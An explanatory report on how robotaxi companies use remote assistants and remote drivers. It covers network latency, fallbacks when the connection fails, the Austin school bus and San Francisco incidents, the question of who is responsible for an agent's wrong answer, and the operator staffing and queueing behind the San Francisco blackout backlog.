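*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives one-way delays from the companies' letters and later correspondence. The round-trip delays below are calculated by assuming the same delay in both directions, except for Motional, which gave a figure for each.

| Company | Usual one-way latency | Worst case | Implied usual round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
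| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | Not given | 300 ms |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not given | 500 ms |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 200–280 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | 400 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms to the vehicle | Not given | 380 ms |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | Not known |

Aurora and Tesla gave no latency figures, and the companies that did may have measured latency differently. Waymo defines it as the time needed to transmit information between the agent and the car, which may exclude delays added by the camera and the screen.

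Markey's office compares these figures with the 300 milliseconds at which research suggests remote driving can become dangerous, citing Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues. But most of the companies' figures are for one-way delay, and a remote driver has to cope with the round-trip delay. As round trips, all the usual figures in the table except May Mobility's are 300 milliseconds or more. These companies say they don't drive their cars remotely; if they did, such delays would be worrying. Tesla's missing figure matters most because its operators do sometimes drive.

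The office also argues that distance increases the risk of delay, pointing to Waymo's slower connections from abroad. Waymo replies that the network route matters more than physical distance, and says its American centres have the same latency despite being over 1,000 miles apart. The German measurements partly support Waymo. A server in Frankfurt responded faster than one in Munich, with a median of 45 milliseconds against 59, even though it was further from the cars, at an average of 270 km against 119 km. However, delays varied more when the car was further from the server. Whatever the cause, Waymo reports an extra 100 milliseconds each way for its centres abroad.

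### When late advice matters

Remote assistance tolerates delay better than remote driving because the vehicle makes its own steering corrections, so a late answer from the operator can't make it swerve more and more widely. The situation the operator is judging, such as a closed lane, also usually stays the same for another half a second.

When a remote operator only gives advice, the time the operator takes to answer matters much more than the network delay. Mutzenich's participants, looking at a monitor, took 5.81 seconds on average to choose a direction for a stopped car. With Waymo's median latencies, the picture behind an equally fast agent's answer would be 6.3 seconds old when the answer reached the car if the agent were abroad, and 6.1 seconds old if the agent were in the United States. In either case, a pedestrian could have walked almost 9 metres in that time.

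Outdated advice is a risk when it concerns something that can change within seconds, such as a gap in traffic, and the vehicle cannot check it. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the Waymo agent in Austin outdated information about the school bus. The NTSB found that the agent answered wrongly, but that finding doesn't show whether the connection was the cause. A transmission delay of a fraction of a second would explain the error only if the bus's signals came on during that delay. They could also have come on while the agent was considering the question.

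May Mobility's block on expired commands would help if the time limit were short enough for the question. A limit that suits a question about a closed lane would be far too long for one about a bus that is about to load children. The car could also withdraw its question when the scene changes and send a new one.

Even up-to-date advice may come too late if the car has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as on a railway crossing. Zoox says its agents never have to respond in real time to avoid a collision, which assumes the car can avoid or escape danger by itself.

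### Ways to drive despite the delay

A predictive display shows the operator where the vehicle will be when a command takes effect. The simplest kind calculates this from the vehicle's speed, its steering angle and the delay, and draws a path or an outline over the delayed video. For a car moving straight ahead at 10 mph with a delay of 0.38 seconds, the outline would be 1.7 metres ahead of where the video shows the car. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) describes newer systems that use machine learning to generate a whole image of the scene in the near future.

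Cardinaels, Ramakers and colleagues (2026), in *Every Move You Make*, tested which predictions help. Twenty-four beginners guided a simulated robot with a constant round-trip delay of 2.56 seconds, the minimum for a signal between the Earth and the Moon. They used delayed video alone or with one of three additions:

- the robot's expected path
- the expected path with a band showing how far bumps or wheel slip might push the robot off it
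- the timing of each command, showing when it would take effect

When shown the robot's expected path, participants finished sooner, found the work less demanding and relied less on moving and waiting. The band also reduced mental effort but did not significantly improve performance. Showing when the robot would respond had no measurable effect, so participants seem to have needed help with where it would go rather than with timing. The delay was constant and nearly seven times as long as Motional's, so the benefit may be smaller for a car on a mobile network.

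A predicted path also can't show a child who ran into the road after the camera recorded the last picture the operator received. A generated picture can't either, but the operator may be less likely to notice the omission because the picture looks like a current view of the street.

Another remedy is trajectory guidance, which leaves the small steering corrections to the vehicle. Delay can still make the trajectory out of date, but it no longer disrupts moment-to-moment steering. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes a test of trajectory guidance with nine drivers. The test excluded runs with an average speed below 18 km/h, so participants couldn't cope with the delay by driving very slowly, which an operator on a real street might do.

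Driving slowly is the simplest remedy, and Tesla caps its remote drivers' speed at 10 mph. But a fixed cap doesn't account for changes in the connection. At 10 mph, a car travels 1.7 metres during a delay of 0.38 seconds. If the delay rose to one second, the car would have to slow to less than 4 mph to cover the same distance during the delay. Neumeier and Facchi have proposed adjusting the speed to the network's performance and planning routes only along roads with a good enough connection.

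Developers can also try to prevent long delays. Neumeier, Walelgne and colleagues suggest fitting SIM cards from several network providers, lowering the video resolution, or switching off the rear camera when the driver doesn't need it. These measures make a failure less likely but can't guarantee a connection.

### When the link fails

The vehicle's software needs a time limit after which it treats the link as lost. The design by Neumeier, Walelgne and colleagues sends a command every 10 milliseconds, so one missing message hardly matters. If the limit is too short, the vehicle will stop for brief interruptions. With a limit of half a second, a car at 30 mph will travel almost 7 metres on its last command before it begins to respond.

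If the link fails during remote assistance, the automated driving system (ADS) is still driving. Waymo's cars can continue until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Nuro says its vehicles automatically come to a safe state. A remotely driven vehicle loses its driver when the link fails, so something on board needs to take over.

Braking in a straight line, the obvious response to a lost connection, can be dangerous. Brettin and others simulated a remotely driven car losing its connection on a city street and braking in front of a human-driven car. They varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted. A rear-end collision was likely even when the first car braked no harder than a human driver would.

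In an older idea, the free corridor, the operator always keeps enough clear road ahead for the vehicle to stop if the link fails. With a half-second time limit and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the corridor would need to be about 37 metres long at 30 mph and 6 metres at 10 mph. Braking twice as hard would shorten the 30 mph corridor to about 22 metres but make a collision from behind more likely. The operator also judges the corridor from delayed video, and someone may walk into it after the link fails. Onboard sensors could detect that person if they work reliably in that place.

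*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a remote operator guiding an automated car through construction works that its automated driving system cannot handle. If the link fails halfway, the only backup is that same system, which was not designed for construction works. It might stop the car safely, but it can't be relied on to do so.

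The researchers would therefore allow remote operation only where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without a connection. The ADS could do this, or a separate system that only has to stop the vehicle safely. Such a system might work where the ADS cannot complete a trip, because stopping safely among the cones is easier than finding a way through them. In another of their examples, the ADS drives on a motorway in dry weather. A remote operator may take over in rain, because the vehicle can still stop safely by itself, but neither may drive in snow.

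The rule would apply to remote assistance as well as remote driving. Developers would have to prove that a vehicle stops safely without a connection, rather than that the connection is reliable. They can test whether it stops safely, but nobody can guarantee a mobile connection, because it depends on masts and network traffic outside the developer's control. A good connection would still help keep the service running.

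Brettin and colleagues argue for this design but have not tested a vehicle built this way. They acknowledge that a system able to stop safely without human help would in effect be Level 4 automation, which is difficult to build and which some developers hope to avoid by using remote operation. The vehicle would also have to recognise when it was about to leave the permitted conditions. They suggest possible exceptions for emergencies, such as rescuing people in a natural disaster. One of the four researchers works for Vay, whose business depends on remote driving.

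Tesla uses remote drivers as a last resort, so they may often be working where its ADS is least reliable. Tesla's letter to Markey mentions a connection check before the drive but doesn't explain what the car does if the connection fails during the drive. At 10 mph, a car braking moderately needs little more than 3 metres to stop. Stopping quickly may be enough protection in an empty car park, but not on a railway crossing or in a live traffic lane, where the car also has to get out of the way.

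## Whether advising a vehicle differs from driving it

Most American robotaxi companies avoid the difficulties of driving over a mobile network by leaving all the driving to the car. Waymo based its reply to Senator Markey on this point, saying that its agents advise while the automated driving system (ADS) drives. Critics answer that a person whose advice sends a car through a red light has done something a driver does, whatever the company calls the job.

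### Waymo's case

In SAE's terms, Waymo's automated driving system performs the entire dynamic driving task, even while it waits for advice, which it can reject. It also avoids collisions without an agent's help. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it has never used remote driving, because remote driving is far more sensitive to latency than remote assistance.

The size of the workforce also supports Waymo's account. About 70 agents are on duty at any time, and the cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, or roughly 340 miles for every hour an agent works. Agents could be driving only a small fraction of that distance.

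The newsletter Changing Lanes compares Waymo's agents to air traffic controllers. The comparison fits the way Waymo divides control, since controllers guide aircraft but pilots fly them and can refuse an unsafe instruction. But a controller's mistake can still cause a collision, so controllers bear some responsibility for safety even though pilots hold the controls.

### The audit by TÜV SÜD

Waymo also has outside support for calling this work remote assistance. In *Independent Audits of Waymo's Safety Case and Remote Assistance Programs*, Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, reviewed its agents' training and working practices and spent several days observing operations. Waymo's letter adds that the auditors assessed whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving. The auditors found that Waymo followed a 2023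 best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group linked to SAE.

The auditors watched agents at work, so their finding is good evidence of what agents do. It does less to settle the dispute, because the best practice already distinguishes remote assistance from remote control. Interiano writes that Aurora led the effort to create these definitions after seeing a need for guidance that separates the two. An auditor can confirm that Waymo's work fits the industry's definition without asking whether that definition is a good guide to responsibility. Waymo's announcement also includes no figure for how often agents answer wrongly.

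Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, raised another objection in an email quoted in *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*. He said that Waymo lacks ongoing independent oversight to show that its daily practice matches its claims.

### Control, judgement and responsibility

A person at the wheel normally controls the car's motion from moment to moment, decides what the car does, and is accountable for the result. Remote assistance can separate these roles, so a simple yes or no to "is the agent driving?" is incomplete.

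SAE's definitions and the TÜV SÜD audit deal mainly with control. The evidence on control favours Waymo, with a possible exception for one tool. The critics' case is about judgement and responsibility. An agent may make the most important decision without ever steering the vehicle, as seems to have happened in Austin.

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was driving east on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. On the other side of the undivided road, a school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law required approaching drivers to stop.

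According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, and another car went by in the lane to its right. The agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

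Until the answer arrived, the car had waited, unlike the drivers of the four cars that had already passed the bus. The ADS still controlled the car's motion afterwards and could presumably have braked for a child. But the order of events strongly suggests that the agent's judgement set the car moving. The ADS may instead have just reached the same wrong conclusion by itself, since Waymo says its software keeps working on a question while it waits.

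The wording of the question may have contributed to the mistake, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean either that it was some other vehicle or that its lights were off. The other cars driving past could also have made the bus look inactive. NTSB has not published what the agent saw or how long the agent took to answer. The agent's location rules out Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines as the cause.

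The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not determined a probable cause. Its investigation was still open in November 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Taking people out of the process would not have prevented every illegal pass, because Waymo's cars had also passed school buses when no agent had made a mistake. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that cars sometimes stopped for a bus, calculated that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved off to get out of the way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, eight weeks before the case on East Oltorf Street.

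NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars in November 2026 after finding that most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the software fix, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. NHTSA will examine what caused the later incidents. Nobody outside Waymo and the investigators knows how many of them followed a wrong answer from an agent. Waymo says it has greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

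### Why the veto did not catch the wrong answer

Waymo's automated driving system (ADS) is designed to reject unsafe paths, but in Austin the way past the school bus may have been clear. Passing was illegal because a child might step out, which the bus's lights and stop arms warn of. A collision check would give the vehicle no reason to stop until a child appeared.

Nor could the car easily check the answer against its own view of the signals, because it had asked about exactly that. A simple calculation shows how much an answer can outweigh the car's own estimate. Suppose the software puts the probability that the signals are active at p, and agents answer correctly with probability r. After an agent says "No", the probability becomes:

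p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

If the car's software puts the probability of active signals at 50% and agents are right 99% of the time, a "No" reduces that probability to 1%. If it started at 95%, it would drop to about 16%. Waymo has not published how its software weighs answers, and these numbers are only an illustration. But a car would gain nothing by asking agents if their answers carried too little weight to change its decision.

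The formula assumes that agents' mistakes are unrelated to whatever confused the car. If glare hid the lights from the software, it may hide them from the agent too, and the answer then deserves less trust.

A developer could make the car harder to mislead into passing a bus, since passing one that is loading children could kill someone, while waiting for one whose signals are off wastes a little time. The car could, for instance, ask a second agent before moving. In the 95% example, a second "No" would bring the probability down to about 0.2% if the two agents made mistakes independently, though two people looking at the same poor picture might make the same mistake.

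Markey's office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The case undermines the broadest version of that assurance, because a robotaxi can detect a conflict between the advice and the scene only if it perceives the scene correctly. The case doesn't show that a Waymo car would follow a suggested path into a cyclist it had detected.

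### The red light in San Francisco

A case from January 2024 looks similar, although the evidence for the agent's part is weaker. A Waymo car stopped at a junction in San Francisco, then started forward while its light was still red. It detected a moped crossing from the side and braked. The moped's rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car. The moped did not touch the car, and nobody reported an injury.

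This account comes from Waymo's own crash report to NHTSA, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces. Waymo did not mention a remote agent in it, and the entry for the type of driver or operator is "None".

A March 2024 Forbes article, quoted in Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, says, citing Waymo, that the car ran the light because of "an incorrect command from a remote operator". *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) says more specifically that the agent told the car the light was green. Waymo's own report confirms that the car moved on red, but the claim of a remote error comes from a journalist's account of what Waymo said. Markey asked the company to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part, but Waymo declined, calling the information confidential.

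If the Forbes account is correct, the ADS did what Waymo says it is designed to do and avoided a collision. The rider fell anyway, presumably while trying to avoid a car that should not have been in the junction.

### What the car does without an answer

Waymo's argument also depends on the car handling the situation safely when no answer comes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car belongs at Level 4 automation if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better classification.

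He had made this argument earlier in 2025 and repeated it after a power cut in San Francisco that December, when Waymo's cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an agent to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that some answers came late. By Waymo's account, some cars that were able to cross added to the congestion while they waited for a person to confirm.

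It is hard to tell how much those cars depended on their agents. Waymo noted in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission that, without an expert review of each stop, nobody can always be certain that the car needed the help it received. A car may get an answer just as it is about to move on its own.

Smith also speculated that agents might have reached the cars but that the ADS rejected all their suggestions. Waymo's later explanation suggests the backlog was the cause instead. Still, the ability to reject bad advice means a car could also reject a useful suggestion and stay where it is.

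### Moving a stopped car at 2 mph

The possible exception on control is Waymo's tool for moving a car that has stopped on a fast road, in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained agent in the United States could prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. At that speed, it would take about 11 seconds to move 10 metres. Waymo said on 17 February that nobody had used the tool outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

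The agent decides that the car will move, and the tool sets the speed. Whether this is driving depends on how the car carries out the command, which Waymo doesn't explain. If the ADS plans the movement and can stop it, the prompt resembles an instruction to pull over. If the command goes straight to the motor and steering, the agent is performing part of the dynamic driving task, which SAE calls remote driving regardless of speed. Waymo's word "prompt" suggests that the ADS stays in control, but the fixed steering angles suggest that the ADS doesn't choose the path.

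Waymo writes in the same answer that no human is able to start driving its cars remotely, which can only be true if using the tool doesn't count as driving. Tesla draws a similar line when it lists its low-speed "nudge" separately from direct control. In either case, the label matters less than whether the car would stop for someone in its way. Having a way to move a stranded car is sensible, since a car stuck in a fast lane is in danger.

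### Suggested paths

A remote agent who proposes a path contributes more of the judgement than one who answers yes or no. The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention When Needed Feels Needlessly Alarmist* quotes Waymo's description of this method and concludes that no one is driving the cars remotely, which is reasonable as a statement about control.

Suggesting a path looks more like driving than giving a one-word answer does, but the car may be better able to check the path than the answer. The amount of detail in advice is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do. A path can also contain an unchecked judgement, such as that the car may cross a solid line to get around a truck.

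### Koopman's thought experiment

Koopman tests the distinction with an imaginary shuttle that follows a fixed track along a public road, so that the only decisions are when to stop and when to go. At first, a person on board works an accelerator and a brake. Koopman then changes the arrangement step by step:

- The person moves to a remote centre, with a video feed and the same controls.
- Two buttons, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
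- The shuttle starts making its own decisions at traffic lights, while the person watches and corrects it.
- When the shuttle cannot tell a light's colour, it stops and asks whether the light is red or green.
- The person no longer watches and connects only when the shuttle asks.
- The buttons become inputs to a machine-learning system, which has learned to move the shuttle when someone presses "go".
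- The company renames the person a "remote assistant".

Someone who wrongly presses "go" at a red light can cause the same crash at every stage. The final stage changes only the job title and the company's description, so Koopman concludes that it cannot remove the person's responsibility.

This is a strong argument against relying on the title, but a less convincing one that nothing important has changed since the person had pedals. Small changes can add up to a different kind of work. Once the shuttle handles most traffic lights alone, the person has given up nearly all control of its motion. Once they stop watching, they can't prevent a mistake the shuttle makes without requesting help.

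Koopman also assumes that pressing "go" practically guarantees the shuttle will move. That assumption appears to fit the car in Austin well, but it doesn't fit a Waymo car that waits for a cyclist before following an agent's path.

### Who answers for a wrong answer

A passenger who tells a driver that the light is green is not driving, and if the driver believes the passenger and runs a red light, the driver is responsible. An empty robotaxi has no human driver to hold responsible, and Koopman points out that a computer cannot be accountable for anything. If the remote operator counts only as an assistant and the automated driving system as the only driver, anyone hurt by the operator's mistake may have to claim a product defect, which he says is harder and more expensive to prove than negligence.

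Koopman would therefore treat agents as remote drivers, with a duty of care to other road users, whenever their advice is very likely to change the vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety. That would include the agent who answered the question about the bus, but not one who reports that the back seat is dirty. He does not want companies to pass all the blame to their agents. In *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) holds the agent and the employer accountable only as far as they avoidably contributed to the harm. In the Austin case, the agent could be accountable for looking carelessly, or the company for writing a confusing question.

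Waymo replies that the ADS is responsible for all real-time driving and decisions, so the agent's role is limited and supporting. Its staff rules suggest that the role still matters for safety. Agents need a driving licence and a clean record, and 45% of them take a random drug and alcohol test every three months. An agent who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and has to retrain. These precautions are sensible because an agent's error can put a car in the wrong place, and they would be harder to explain if the ADS could catch every error.

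Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. Waymo has good evidence on serious crashes. Over 127 million driverless miles, it reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers had in the same areas, and that record would include any such crash that followed an agent's mistake. But the figure doesn't count illegal passes in which nobody is hurt, like the one in Austin. Outsiders also can't judge the agents' share of the risk, because Waymo hasn't published how often agents answer wrongly or how often the car acts on those wrong answers.

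## How many vehicles one operator can serve

An agent who only gives advice can help one car and then move on to the next. How many cars one agent can serve depends mainly on how often the cars need help and how long each answer takes. It also depends on how many cars need help at once. Too many simultaneous requests caused serious trouble in San Francisco in December 2025.

### The fan-out formula

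Fan-out is the number of robots or vehicles that one person can serve effectively. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

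fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can serve, is the time a robot can work unattended (its neglect time) divided by the time the operator spends helping it, plus 1. The division gives the number of robots that can work unattended while the operator helps one, and the 1 counts the robot receiving help. If a delivery robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 9/1 + 1 = 10. A remotely driven car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is close to 1.

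Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of the work is thinking and an observer can't tell whether a quiet operator is planning or daydreaming. For a remote operator, the interaction also includes understanding the scene, which took from about 5 seconds to nearly 3 minutes in the experiments described earlier. A longer neglect time isn't always better, because a robot that moves at half speed may need help half as often but also gets less done.

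The formula gives a theoretical maximum. Ten of these delivery robots would keep the operator busy every minute, and the arrangement would work only if no two robots ever needed help at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Applying that limit would reduce the maximum from ten robots to seven.

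### Adding the time robots spend waiting

Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula to account for two kinds of waiting. A robot may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, or it may wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and hasn't noticed that it needs help.

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1

If each delivery robot also waits 30 seconds in the queue and 90 seconds for the operator to notice its problem, the fan-out falls from 10 to 540/(60 + 30 + 90) + 1 = 4.

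To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, supervise four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Participants had to adjust the drones' routes and schedules as the mission changed. They took an average of 81.5 seconds to deal with a drone's problem. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in the queue, but 264 seconds when nobody noticed the problem.

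Including the waits cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The cut was smallest with the most automated version, in which the drones carried out their main tasks unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Participants using another version, which showed upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected drones that needed help immediately. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles someone could control, not a prediction.

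The longest waits should be much less common with robotaxis, because a car can send a request without someone having to notice its problem first. But it can only do this for problems it detects. If its software doesn't register that it is blocking a fire engine, it may not send a request.

### What Waymo's staffing figures show

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent, according to Waymo's letter to Markey. This ratio is not a fan-out, because Waymo doesn't assign cars to particular agents and some cars are parked or charging. The fleet drove 4 million miles a week, so if the cars averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 would be moving at any time, or 23 per agent.

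The figures also give an upper bound on the human attention each trip receives. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 705,600 minutes of work a week, which is an average of at most 1.8 minutes for each of the 400,000 trips. The true average must be lower, since agents also help empty cars, deal with crashes and wait for requests.

This limit doesn't show how often the cars ask for help. In 1.8 minutes, an agent could give ten answers of about 10 seconds each, or a single long one. Agents might also be idle most of the time, with many trips needing no help. Requests could also far outnumber answers, because the software resolves most requests itself.

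Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote operators step in, and all seven declined to say. Waymo argued that the figures would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. May Mobility reasonably objected that companies don't count sessions in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. A shared definition of a session would solve that problem.

Citing American press reports, *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) states that Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 1.5 workers per car, who stepped in every 2 to 5 kilometres. These figures date from 2023, and the original distance may have been in miles. The staffing ratio is hard to compare with Waymo's because Waymo's 70 agents are those on duty at one time, while Cruise's 1.5 workers per car may cover all shifts and other support jobs.

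The assistance rate is more useful for comparison. Waymo's cars drive about 10 miles per trip, including empty miles. At the rate Guillaud gives for Cruise, a car would need help three to eight times in that distance. Waymo's 70 agents could keep up if each answer took no more than about 33 seconds at the lower rate, or 13 at the higher one, so the staffing figures alone can't rule out a rate as high as Cruise's. But Waymo says its cars now make far fewer requests per mile than they used to.

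*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) estimates that a fleet of remotely driven trucks needs about 0.6 operators per truck to avoid delays. With 0.5, the average wait stays below 20 minutes, which might be acceptable for freight but not for a car stopped in traffic.

Waymo's February figures are out of date. Its fleet had grown to about 4,000 cars by October 2026, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). At 43 cars per agent, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. The number could be lower because Waymo expects requests per mile to keep falling.

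### Why a shared pool helps

Even when agents have enough time on average, requests don't arrive evenly. Suppose an answer takes 30 seconds on average and requests come at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait for a single agent is:

wait = answer time × b / (1 − b)

where b is the share of time the agent is busy. The table compares one agent with ten who share a queue. The numbers are hypothetical and assume that answer times also vary at random.

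| Share of time busy | Average wait with one agent | Average wait with ten agents sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 s | 0.2 s |
| 70% | 70 s | 2 s |
| 90% | 270 s | 20 s |

Waits grow quickly as agents approach full workload, but sharing a queue shortens them greatly because all ten agents are unlikely to be busy at once. This is a strong reason for Waymo to use a common pool instead of giving each agent a fixed group of cars. The pool isn't completely shared, though, since agents can only answer the types of request they are certified for.

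Sharing operators among cars works well as long as the cars need help for unrelated reasons, but a single event can make many of them need help at once. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) estimates that about 19,000 remote operators working shifts could support driverless vehicles across the United States if each vehicle needed five minutes of help once every 397 hours. Those operators could not help 147,000 vehicles that needed a remote driver at the same moment.

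*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) uses queueing theory to estimate how many remote operators a fleet of driverless taxis needs when requests for help arrive in batches. It bases staffing on batch size and aims for demand to exceed the number of operators only 0.1% of the time. It is hard for a company to know how large a batch to expect, particularly from an event its fleet has never encountered.

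### The San Francisco blackout

The power cut of 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but some waited for an agent to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its driverless service, when its fleet was smaller, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

In a timeline for the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic signals were out by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above usual and agents took longer to reply, which left some cars standing at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began sending more cars to park or return to their depots.

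Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, although Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of them. The cars continued by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. People had to retrieve them after the others, which could number up to 64.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew, and a dispatcher who was trying to get it moved was still on hold ten minutes after calling Waymo. A city bus or tram lost 41 minutes behind a stopped car.

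Waymo's telephone line for emergency services had a backlog too. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call took 53 minutes. These delays made the other backlog more harmful, because the city couldn't quickly tell Waymo which cars to move first.

Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Suspending rides stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to get through dark junctions or find somewhere to park. SFMTA acknowledges that its records can't fully separate the effects of Waymo's cars from those of the power cut. The records are probably also incomplete, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

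### How a surge becomes a backlog

In a hypothetical example, ten agents each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 20 requests a minute. Normally 10 arrive each minute, so the agents are busy half the time. Then a power cut occurs, and 30 requests arrive each minute for 20 minutes.

During the surge, the backlog grows by 10 cars a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue then will wait 10 minutes for an answer. After requests return to normal, the agents need another 20 minutes to clear the backlog. Over the full hour, the cars send 1,000 requests and the agents can answer 1,200, so there would seem to be enough agents if you looked only at the hourly average.

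A real surge could be worse, because a waiting car may block others that then also need help. In his post about the blackout, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He speculated that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could cause far longer delays than a shortage of agents alone. For instance, if agents answered requests in order of arrival, they might try to help cars stuck in a jam before helping the car at the front that was blocking them.

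Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars crossed dark signals without notable trouble in the early afternoon, which supports his view. But the software also created the surge in requests by sending them for confirmation and waiting for a reply, so the two causes are hard to separate.

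Waymo's changes address both. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives its cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The second change is likely to help more. In the hypothetical example, preventing the backlog would take either a third fewer surge requests or five more agents.

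Neither change would necessarily help with a different kind of event. Guillaud describes how fireworks disrupted Waymo's cars in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and traffic jams drained many of their batteries. Zoox takes robotaxis out of service when its agents are too busy. This approach is more general because it doesn't depend on what caused the surge, though it works best before the cars get stuck.

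### Idle time

If a company hires enough agents for a surge, they will have little to do on an ordinary day. With the five extra agents, the team in the example would be idle two-thirds of the time.

Too little work can be a problem as well as too much. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier research showing that boredom and complacency can reduce situation awareness. Their own experiment provides only indirect evidence of this, because each session lasted half an hour and included regular changes of plan. Participants missed problems even with the most automated version, but the results can't show how someone performs late in a long shift after an hour without a request.

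Waymo agents get an alert when a car needs help, so boredom is less likely to make them miss a request. A bored agent could still respond slowly or assess the scene carelessly. The companies log their sessions, so they could check whether answers are slower or less accurate after long quiet periods.

### Shifts and fatigue

Four of the seven companies gave Markey details of their working hours.

| Company | Length of shift | Breaks and other limits |
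|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks away from the desk; three or four working days a week |
| Waymo | 9 hours in its examples, including 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Agents can log out when tired |
| Tesla | About 8.5 hours, 7.5 of them at the desk | Two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch; no more than five days in a row |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours and 15 minutes, nearly 7 hours of them active | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, and a 30-minute lunch |

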